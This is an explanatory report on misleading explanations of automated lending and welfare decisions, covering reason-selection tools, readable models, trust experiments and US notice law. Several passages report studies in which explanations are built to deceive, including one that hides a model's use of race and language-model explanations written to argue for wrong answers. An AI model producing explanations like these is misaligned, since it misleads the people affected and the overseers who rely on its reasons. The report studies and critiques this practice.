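| State what the letter asserts | One letter |
| Reconstruct the decision process | Documents and staff, plus stored cases to check the result |
| Compare the letter with the process | The letter template and the reconstruction |
| Check whether the same reason always leads | A set of letters |
| Change factors and rerun the decision | The model, rules and thresholds, or a way to submit test cases |
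| Repeat the explanation | The model and the explanation software |
| Record failures by type | The results of the other steps |

An auditor who sees only the letters can tell that something is probably wrong, but rarely what the true reason for a decision was. Even an auditor with full access may not catch a provider that sets out to deceive, for example by choosing the most convenient of several true explanations.

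### What US examiners found

The CFPB's examination teams include technologists who can analyse lenders' data and test their models. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that they found some car lenders using models with more than a thousand variables. The lenders hadn't done enough to ensure that their adverse action notices complied with the rules, including in how they selected reasons for refusals based on the model's score. They also hadn't validated that their selection process gave accurate results.

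Examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods for identifying the principal reasons. The lenders updated their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

The CFPB found missing checks, but it didn't report whether any notices gave wrong reasons, or how many. It didn't name the lenders, and it warns that its plural wording may refer to a single company. The requirement to validate post-hoc methods came from a circular that the CFPB withdrew later in 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the withdrawal didn't change the underlying rule that reasons must be accurate.

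### Testing the tools that select reasons

The circular didn't specify how a lender should check its method, but researchers working with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, had tried some ways to do it. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested tools from five companies and four open-source versions on real credit records. They selected 3,000 applicants whom a model would have refused because their predicted probability of default was above 10%. Each tool had to identify the four factors that contributed most to each refusal.

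In one test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named factors. If only those four mattered, the model should refuse this other applicant too. In another test, they changed the four factors, generally for the better, and reran the model. If the refusal depended on those factors, the predicted risk should fall. These are the average results for models with hundreds of factors:

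| How the four factors were chosen | Similar applicants accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | Down 4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | Up 1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | None | 2% |

On these models, LIME did little better than random choice. The predicted risk could rise because the researchers changed as many factors as possible, sometimes in an unfavourable direction. LIME did better on a simple logistic regression. That model accepted 18% of the similar applicants with LIME's factors, compared with 9% for the best type of SHAP tool and 27% for random factors.

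Some tools used SHAP but ranked factors by the size of their values, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. With one of these tools, the model accepted 24% of the similar applicants. Such a tool would rank Maria's income second and give it as a reason against her, although her income lowered her risk.

Even the best tools rarely identified four factors that could be changed to reverse a refusal. Many applicants were far above the threshold for refusal, and each factor in a large model has only a small effect. Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to find a realistic route to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. The companies proposed an average of seven or eight changes for the simple models, but 62 for one complex model and 137 for the other.

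On the complex models, two tools of the best type had an average of only 1.8 of the four factors in common. Grouping related factors, such as different measures of late payment, raised the average to about 2.3. Some of the disagreement therefore came from naming different but similar data fields, which may not matter once a lender translates the fields into broader reasons.

The researchers had no known right answers, so they could compare the tools with each other and with random choice but couldn't measure how often a tool was correct. A factor the model never used could also pass the matching test if it usually moved together with one the model did use. The company that supplied the data required some factor descriptions to be hidden, so the researchers couldn't test how lenders turn factors into the wording of a notice. The tools also explained only the model, not any separate rules a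 lender may have, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy on record. A tool that did perfectly in these tests could therefore still have produced Maria's letter.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* found that factor rankings varied among 100 models that differed only in their random starting point and predicted defaults almost equally well. The study measured average importance, so it doesn't show how often the reasons for an individual refusal would change.

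Sudjianto and Burakov warn that contributions can add up exactly to the difference in scores even when the comparison group is inappropriate. A lender that checks only the total would therefore approve both comparison groups they tested, although the two often produced different leading reasons.

### Using a model that people can read

Another remedy is to use a model that doesn't need a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that designers should build readable ones from the start. If the model is simple enough, the lender can take the reasons directly from its calculation instead of relying on an approximation that could be wrong. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and adds that most people who use machine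 learning never try to build a readable model.

Denmark's public employment service has used a decision tree with only five variables. As Berman describes it, jobseekers who aren't confident of finding work get an 83% risk of future unemployment, whatever their other circumstances. For more confident jobseekers, the tree also uses age, previous employment and migration status. For example, an immigrant from a non-Western country who is over 56 and expects to find a job within six months gets a 64% risk. The agency could print the whole tree as a flowchart, so jobseekers could see which answers would have led to a different result.

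The Danish tree shows that an employment service can use a very small model, but not that Sweden could have done so without losing accuracy, because the two countries have different data. The tree also explains only the predicted risk. If the agency used a threshold to decide who got help, it would still need to mention that threshold in its letters.

A readable model also doesn't help people who aren't allowed to read it. Poland's employment service scored jobseekers on 24 questions and used the total to assign them to one of three groups. Anyone with the scoring rules could have worked out the result by hand, but the service didn't disclose the rules.

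The best evidence on accuracy comes from Sweden, where the employment service tested two simpler models against its neural network. The network was correct for 68% of jobseekers. A linear model, which adds up weighted factors, was correct for 66%, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models was correct for 74%.

Berman concludes that a simpler model could have met the agency's goals equally well or better. The comparison supports this for the Swedish tool, with two caveats. All three models had to respect the same limits on how many people could join the scheme, so the percentages partly reflect how well each model worked within those limits. The percentages also measure whether the agency correctly judged who needed support, not whether the scheme helped them.

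The 74% figure may also partly reflect better information. It comes from an agency report that focused on the importance of how long people had been registered, while the network did not use current unemployment duration. If the combined model used registration time, some of its advantage could have come from that factor rather than its simpler form.

With a linear model, the agency could tell a jobseeker that a good local job market reduced their estimated need for support by 3 points, while long unemployment added 5 and looking for part-time work added 2. Berman calls such an explanation accurate by design, because the points come from the model itself. This is mostly right, but "added 5 points" still needs a point of comparison, such as the average jobseeker. Omar's lender also used a model that added up points, and the main reason for his result changed with each comparison.

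A readable model doesn't prevent mistakes elsewhere in the process either. Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard, but the company allegedly still gave applicants the wrong reasons because its menu of reasons left out some of the model's variables.

### Keeping the complex model and testing its explanations

The main argument for keeping a complex model is that it may predict default better, so lenders could refuse fewer people who would have repaid. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the best complex model that Blattner and Spiess built themselves would identify the defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 82% for their logistic regression. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* found that a machine learning model using both credit records and bank account data was the most predictive in the study and had the highest approval rates at most levels of risk.

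These results don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing the best readable model. The logistic regression used only a few factors, while the complex models used hundreds, so part of the gap could come from the extra data. The advantage of the model with bank account data also came partly from that data. A fair test would compare a complex model with a carefully built readable one, using the same data for both.

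The Swedish result makes that test worth running before a lender or agency commits to a complex model. If the readable model predicts about as well, there is little reason to accept the extra risk of a wrong explanation. If it predicts clearly worse, a complex model with tested explanations is defensible, since applicants also suffer when a lender misjudges their risk.

The lender would then have to test the explanations on its own model, because tools that work on a simple model can fail on a complex one. It should choose the tests and pass marks before seeing the results, and repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model. The tests should include finished letters, since their wording can be false even when the list of factors behind it is accurate.

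### Rewriting the letter

Some of the mismatch can be removed without changing the model. Berman proposes a new letter for Swedish jobseekers who get a place. It says a statistical tool estimates their need for support from many factors. The agency then uses this estimate and its "current enrolment criteria" to put people into one of three categories: too near to the job market, suitable for the scheme, or too far away. The letter gives the person's category and ends with the caseworker's statement, "I agree with this assessment."

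This wording removes the false implications that the software compared the factors in the person's file and found unemployment duration the most important, and that the agency used statistics to work out whether a supervisor would help this person. The reference to enrolment criteria shows that the agency's choices affect the result, and the last sentence separates the caseworker's judgement from the tool's output. Berman intends the template only for cases where the caseworker really agrees.

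The new letter omits all the personal reasons. Berman leaves out the factors because LIME ranks them unreliably, and the person's chance of finding a job because it is confusing when it doesn't account for how long they have been unemployed. As a result, everyone in the same category gets the same explanation and can't tell from it which data to check. This is a small loss, since the old letter named factors without giving their values.

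The wording would also still be false for anyone whose result the system had randomly reversed for research. Those people would need a different letter, saying that their case was decided at random.

Adding unemployment duration to the model would be a modest change and would let the agency write a more informative letter. The agency could tell a jobseeker that their need for support was 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that it currently recommended the scheme for people between 3 and 7. The jobseeker would learn how close they were to a different result, but not why their score was 4.

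Berman also suggests letting people ask questions such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" The system could answer by changing the city in the person's file and rerunning the decision, without using LIME. This would show exactly how the tool's result changes, but it might mislead the person about their job prospects, since moving could raise their score without helping them find a job.

Maria's lender could fix her letter without giving up any useful information. Its software would only have to read the number of the rule that blocked her application and print the matching sentence: "We do not lend more than $10,000 to people who have been in their current job for less than six months."

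## Effects on trust and reliance

Until a misleading explanation is corrected, its effects depend largely on whether people believe it. Researchers have tested how people respond to such explanations, but they use "trust" to mean different things in different experiments.

### What the experiments measure

Stated trust is what people say about a system, for example in a questionnaire, while reliance is what they do, such as replacing their own answer with the system's. Trust is calibrated if people trust a system more the more trustworthy it is.

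Suppose Karim, a loan officer, reviews 100 recommendations from a model, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, he follows 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, he says he trusts the model more, and he follows 76 of the right ones and 19 of the wrong ones. He also relies on the model more, but he now makes 23 mistakes instead of 16.

Explanations can also help people calibrate their trust. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which explanations revealed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow in the background. Participants then rightly trusted the classifier less.

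### Leaving out the factors people object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could make people accept a model they would otherwise reject. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out the facts the students wanted. One of its rules classed African American men as risky if they didn't pay rent.

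In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, so the experiment measured stated trust.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Match with the model's decisions | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
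| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's decisions about equally well, which is possible because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. The students' opinions depended on whether they saw race and gender in the explanation, and they gave this reason in their written comments.

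This is an early result from a small study. Each group had about ten people, so 9.1% and 10% probably represent one student each. The gap between those groups and the other two is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be. The participants, whom the paper calls domain experts, were students who risked nothing by saying yes, and only 16 of the 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions.

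Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that people may be harder to mislead when they can choose the questions.

Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online for another early experiment. They excluded anyone who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, which left 140. Each participant saw 25 film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative, with the supposedly decisive words highlighted. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted words that supported the wrong one. On average, participants rated their agreement that the label was correct at 3.74 out of 5 for the original labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

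The experiment measured belief in a label, not trust in the system. It's hard to know what caused the tiny difference, though it looks alarming. No group saw the labels without highlighted words, so the highlighting may have contributed little to the result. People can usually tell whether a film review is positive by reading it, and some participants may not have read closely.

The researchers also tested whether software trained on examples marked as honest or deceptive could detect explanations in which they had deleted some words or distorted the weights. It was right more than 90% of the time when the changes were large, but rarely more than 60% of the time when they were slight, compared with 50% for guessing. A second method, which needs no marked examples, trains a set of similar models and flags explanations that differ unusually from theirs. It caught even small deletions but missed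 milder distortions of the weights.

Both methods need many decisions with their explanations, so they could help an auditor but not someone with only one decision letter. No amount of data would let them detect a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match, because detecting it requires knowing the animals. Participants didn't judge the deleted words or distorted weights, so the results don't show whether software is better than people at noticing them.

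### Answers that people can hardly check

Sadeghi and colleagues chose tasks where people would struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Their 162 participants predicted, for example, whether someone had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day and whether water was safe to drink. They then saw the prediction of a supposedly intelligent system and could change their answer. The system actually guessed at random, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right exactly half the time.

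One group also got explanations. For example, an explanation might be that the system had predicted a low risk of stroke because 86% of people with similar values were at low risk. The percentage came from real records, but the system had not used it to make the prediction.

In this experiment, explanations increased both stated trust and reliance. When participants had first disagreed with the system, their odds of switching to its answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation. Among those with no confidence in their first answer, about 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without one. The odds of expressing a higher level of trust were 2.68 times as high with an explanation. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for switching runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the real effect could be slight. The experiment also compared these explanations with no explanation, rather than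 with a faithful one. With a faithful explanation, people would have known that the system was guessing, and presumably few would have followed it.

Language models can write misleading explanations much more fluently. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true statements were from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, with or without an explanation by GPT-3, and participants could revise their rating, so the experiment measured changes in belief.

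A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Explanations whose reasoning didn't support their conclusion were 0.35 points less convincing for false headlines, but the researchers found no significant difference for true ones.

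Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, but this difference may partly reflect how much room the rating scale left for change. If someone already rates a true headline at 4 on the five-point scale, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3. The comparison between labels with and without explanations doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the explanations themselves persuaded people.

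*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) is a partial test of calibration because it measured stated trust in both right and wrong answers. Each of the 205 participants rated their trust in 40 answers to test questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations that a language model had written to be persuasive.

The paper's main finding is that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, with average ratings of 4.59 and 4.53. But these averages cover only the roughly 65% of cases in which participants said they were relying on the explanation. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Across all cases the averages were 4.75 and 4.38, so participants did trust right answers more, though not by much.

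The study can't show how much the persuasive writing contributed, because no wrong answer came with a plain explanation, but it gives better evidence about which styles work. The most convincing explanations tended to combine citations, statistics or formulas with a neutral tone. Explanations that used flattery or displays of empathy were generally less convincing.

In both language model studies, a deceptive explanation was one that argued for a wrong answer. Neither study tested explanations that misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Both used models well behind today's best, which could probably write more persuasive explanations.

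### Explanations that contain no information

An explanation may raise stated trust even if it has no content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues on a system that recommended healthy choices. People considered the system more trustworthy when it explained its recommendations. The increase was the same when the explanation was "placebic", which means it looked like an explanation but gave them no information.

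Shymanski and colleagues tested whether such explanations also help people do a task. They divided 189 participants equally into three groups and asked them to choose the best age for people to start claiming US Social Security, the public pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another got an empty one, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

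| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |

The group with useful explanations did significantly better than the group with empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI system. A lender that asks customers whether they are satisfied with its explanations might therefore learn nothing about how good the explanations are. The experiment didn't measure trust. Empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanations did.

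Who people think wrote an explanation may also affect their trust. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. If that holds more widely, a caseworker's signature on an automated letter could make its reasons more convincing without making them more accurate.

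### When explanations lower trust or change nothing

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to judge whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's answers shown. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, highlighted random words, or gave no explanation. The researchers measured stated trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by how often people switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one. They had 286 valid responses.

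| Classifier's accuracy | Explanation | Stated trust | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |

None of the explanations raised the trust people reported. Explanations made of random words lowered it significantly for the classifier that was right 76% of the time, where people could see both odd explanations and a fair number of mistakes. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did.

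With the best classifier, people who saw faithful explanations reported trusting it slightly less than people who saw none, but they followed its wrong answers six times as often. The sixfold difference is uncertain because the classifier was so accurate that each participant saw only about one wrong answer. Still, a questionnaire alone would have suggested that faithful explanations made people more cautious.

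Long explanations can lower trust even when accurate. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that choose actions based on beliefs and goals, full explanations led to less trust than no explanation. Explanations of why the agent had chosen one action over another led to more trust than full explanations. The paper suggests that the full explanations may have been too long or complex.

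*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which no type of explanation affected how well people did a task they knew little about. It also cites findings that people tend to trust algorithmic recommendations even when given no explanation.

### Why the results conflict

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement depends on whether people can check the answer. When they can, they judge the system by its performance and may ignore its explanations. Otherwise, a convincing explanation is one of the few things they can use to judge it.

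The best support comes from Fan and colleagues, because they varied difficulty within one experiment:

| Difficulty of the question | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| High | 4.52 | 4.72 |

People trusted right answers much more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard ones. Being able to check an answer can't fully explain how explanations affect trust, though. Most people can judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, yet explanations still seem to have led some of Papenmeier and colleagues' participants into error.

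Expertise doesn't necessarily help people recognise an unfaithful explanation, though it should help them check answers. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers, a measure of stated trust. Each explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of an image and came with a score, always close to 0 or 1, for how faithfully it represented the model.

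Doctors looking at chest X-rays judged models by the area highlighted. On a scale from −2 to 2, highlighting the relevant area raised their ratings by 1.8 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.1 points when it was low. The faithfulness score itself had no significant effect on their ratings, and one doctor wrote that the highlighted area mattered more than any score. Relying on the highlighting is risky because it can look plausible and still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

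The researchers conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Faithfulness had a significant effect on laypeople in only one of four comparisons, in which doctors with no relevant training judged models that distinguished male butterflies from female ones. It had no significant effect on students judging X-rays. More importantly, participants could read the faithfulness score next to the picture. The study therefore doesn't show that laypeople can detect an unfaithful explanation without a score, and refusal letters don't include one.

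Doctors don't seem to be the only people who judge a model by the area it highlights. When the researchers taught students and doctors to tell two butterfly species apart, both groups favoured models that highlighted the relevant area and largely ignored the score.

Education had a similarly mixed effect in the study by Fan and colleagues, who describe highly educated people as more resistant to misleading explanations. People with doctoral or professional degrees trusted wrong answers about as much as people with a high school diploma did, with average ratings of 4.31 and 4.37. The more educated group trusted right answers more than the other group did (4.87 compared with 4.63), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

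Feeling knowledgeable may not protect people either. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

The factor that best connects the experiments is whether an explanation fits what people expect. Law students accepted a biased model when its explanation listed the facts they thought it should use. Doctors favoured models that appeared to focus where a doctor would. Nobody would expect random words in a tweet to be the reason for a decision, so that explanation gave people obvious grounds for doubt.

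This also limits what the tweet experiment shows about faithfulness. Its random explanations were both unfaithful and implausible, so the drop in trust may have come entirely from their implausibility. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test explanations that look sensible but misrepresent the model. Sadeghi and colleagues later tested such explanations and found that trust rose.

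### From users to the people affected

Nearly all of these participants were in Karim's position rather than Maria's. They judged a model, or received advice that they could accept or reject. An applicant like Maria can't overturn a refusal by disagreeing with it, so her trust in the letter would show in what she did next, such as paying down her cards, giving up or complaining. Experiments on whether people challenge decisions address this more directly.

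One finding that probably does carry over is that people can't tell an explanation is unfaithful if it sounds reasonable. Applicants are even worse placed to notice than most of the participants, because they usually see only one decision. "Card balances" is also the kind of reason people expect from a lender.

The size of the effects is much less certain to carry over. Unlike a paid participant reading film reviews, someone who has just been refused a loan has a motive to look for faults in the explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which people complied with a small request almost as readily for a nonsensical reason as for a real one, but paid attention to the reason when the request was larger. Applicants also know their own circumstances, so Maria would notice if a letter cited missed payments when she had missed none, though not if it left out a rule she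 had never heard of.

An applicant may also want something different from an explanation than the organisation does. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) makes this point about apps that assess medical symptoms. The app's explanation is meant to build enough trust for people to follow its advice about where to seek care, while the user wants to know what is causing the symptoms. A lender might likewise be satisfied with a letter that applicants accept, even if it doesn't help them get a loan next time. High trust among applicants would then be poor evidence that the letters help them.

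The findings apply most directly to loan officers and caseworkers, who use these systems to make decisions about other people. They often have many cases and can't easily check a prediction about someone's future. If a convincing explanation leads one of them to follow a wrong recommendation, the applicant suffers most of the harm, perhaps without ever seeing the explanation.

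## Contesting a decision, and what the law requires of the reasons

Someone who thinks an automated decision was wrong can ask the organisation to reconsider it, complain to a regulator or go to court. In each case they have to say what was wrong, and the explanation may be the only information they have. If it misrepresents how the decision was reached, they may challenge the wrong thing.

### What a person needs in order to contest

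To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts the organisation used, how they counted, and what would have changed the result. Maria's lender could have told her this in a few lines by stating its rule about new jobs, the start date it had on file and the amount it would have approved. She could then have checked the date. If she had been a nurse for ten years and had only changed hospitals, she could have argued for an exception.

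With the letter she actually got, she would probably start with her card balances. She would find that the 82% figure was out of date, ask the credit bureau to correct it, and reapply for $12,000 a few weeks later. She would be refused again under the same rule. The correction would be justified, but it could not reverse the refusal. If she looked instead at the other reason, the length of her credit history, she might give up, since only time can change that.

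A wrong reason can also lead someone to collect useless evidence. The 50-year-old Swedish jobseeker could spend weeks preparing a complaint about age discrimination, although his age had counted in his favour. The agency could reject his complaint without examining the part of the decision he might have had grounds to question.

True but incomplete reasons can still mislead people. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant whose lender tells her to raise her income and reduce her debt, but not that time in her current job also counts. She may take a better-paid job and be refused again because she is new in it.

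The reason that would most help someone contest a decision may also differ from the one that would most help them get approved next time. An explanation that lists only what an applicant can easily change would leave out race, even if race had largely decided the case. Barocas and colleagues warn that such an explanation could convince people that they had control over the result.

### Recognising a wrong decision

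People also have to recognise that a decision is wrong before they can contest it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested which explanations help people recognise wrong decisions. Their study, *Credit where credit is due*, was for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial services regulator. The researchers showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications, each with the applicant's details, an algorithm's decision and an explanation. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for right answers.

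Two of the decisions, an approval and a refusal, were correct. The other three were mistaken refusals:

- The algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- It relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to the third.

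In this table, the first column of figures gives the percentage of participants, and the others give the difference from it in percentage points.

| | All available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
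| Challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More than 90% of participants in every group caught the false record, because they could compare the details the algorithm had used with the applicant's real ones. Maria couldn't have done this from her letter, which mentioned her card balances but not the 82% figure.

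Participants did worse when the data was right but the algorithm's reasoning was poor, and worse still when they were given more information about that reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether it made sense. These people made more mistakes than those who saw only the available data, but were more confident.

This suggests that a more complete explanation doesn't always make a decision easier to contest. But it isn't a good argument for hiding the rule from Maria. All the participants saw the applicant's full details, knew that the algorithm could be wrong, and had to choose between accepting and challenging its decision. Real applicants are seldom asked to make that choice, and Maria could hardly object to a rule she had never heard of. A lender could state the rule and also tell applicants that they may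 ask for an exception.

The two cases of poor reasoning also had no answer that participants could check. The researchers counted these refusals as wrong because they predicted from their own data that the applicants would keep up their payments. People who knew little about the algorithm may have done better by asking themselves whether they would lend to someone who earned £280,000.

None of the explanations was deliberately false, so the experiment can't show how much a false reason reduces successful challenges. It also ended once participants had decided whether to object, so no one had to prepare a case.

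### Whether the process seems fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people feel about a process they can contest. Their 267 participants read about an invented process for approving loans for either a holiday or a home. The descriptions varied in whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision.

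Explanations improved participants' views of the information applicants received, and the right to contest improved their views of the procedure. Both views were linked to how fair participants found the process overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the purpose of the loan made a difference, though a study of this size could miss a small effect.

Even when applicants had a right to appeal, participants could still give poor ratings to applicants' say in the process and their influence over the outcome. Human oversight may also have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. That is a reasonable worry, since one official may grant an exception that another would refuse.

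The study measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that anyone would have won an appeal. A lender could presumably make its process seem fairer by adding an explanation and an appeal form, even if the explanation was wrong and the appeals never changed a decision.

### What a US credit notice must contain

In the US, Regulation B governs adverse action notices. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. In its official commentary, the CFPB requires the reasons in a notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out any principal reason. It has to give the actual reason, such as the age of an applicant's car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit risk.

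The commentary leaves Maria's lender little room to argue that its letter was accurate because it had considered her card balances. If a lender combines a score with an employee's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. A lender must also name the factor behind an automatic denial like Maria's.

The CFPB also doesn't let a lender substitute a credit bureau's reasons for its own. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Disclosing those factors isn't enough, because they explain the score and may have little to do with why this lender refused this applicant.

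Many lenders use a form with a list of reasons to tick. According to the appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, ticking the closest reason isn't enough if it isn't the one the lender used. For example, a lender that counts references from banks but not from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", because an applicant who read "insufficient credit references" might get one from a finance company. If the true reason isn't on the form, the lender has to add it or tick "other" and explain. Earnest's menu allegedly led its employees to select reasons that weren't the ones used, which the appendix rules out.

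These rules strictly require accurate reasons but little detail. A notice can comply without giving the value the lender used or the change that would have led to approval, so it can leave out most of what a person needs to contest the decision.

### What makes a reason "principal"

Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor Regulation B properly defines a principal reason. Suppose a lender rejected an applicant with a past bankruptcy and slightly high card balances. The bankruptcy counted most heavily against her, but paying down her cards would have been enough for approval. The lender could reasonably call either one the principal reason.

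The choice depends on what the notice is for. If applicants deserve to know what counted against them most, the lender should name the bankruptcy. If the aim is to help them get credit, the card balances are more useful, and an applicant who reads only about the bankruptcy may wrongly conclude that her case is hopeless.

The Act's legislative history shows that Congress wanted notices to teach applicants where their credit status was deficient. It gives a recent change of employment as one example of a useful reason, which is very close to what Maria's letter left out. But that goal could justify naming either the bankruptcy or the card balances. The CFPB doesn't settle the question either, since it accepts comparisons that can produce different reasons, as Omar's case showed.

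Barocas and colleagues argue that this freedom gives lenders a new kind of power over applicants. A lender decides what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend, so it has to choose which outcome to explain. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan, which would earn the lender more, without telling her what she would need for a cheaper one. She might not realise that a cheaper loan was possible.

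### The withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

As more lenders adopted machine learning, the CFPB published two circulars on how the notice rules applied to it. The central point of the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), was that lenders using complex algorithms couldn't excuse missing or inaccurate reasons by saying their models were too complicated to explain. The consultancy FedFin noted in *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* that lenders remained responsible even if another company supplied the model. In the second circular, published in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to rely on the sample list of reasons when it didn't contain the true one.

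The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The agency gave general reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, was cutting back its enforcement, and didn't think companies had relied on the guidance in a way that required keeping it. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

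The duty to give accurate reasons still applies after the withdrawal, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The main point of the 2023 circular is also in the regulation's appendix. But lenders lost a clear statement of how the duty applies to complex models, four months after the CFPB published its examiners' findings about car lenders. The agency also said it would limit its enforcement to what the law required of it. Other federal regulators and the states can still act, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

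In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B itself. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects that the rule amends: disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The list doesn't include notices. The rule took effect on 21 July, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked on 24 August, still contained the warning against ticking the closest reason.

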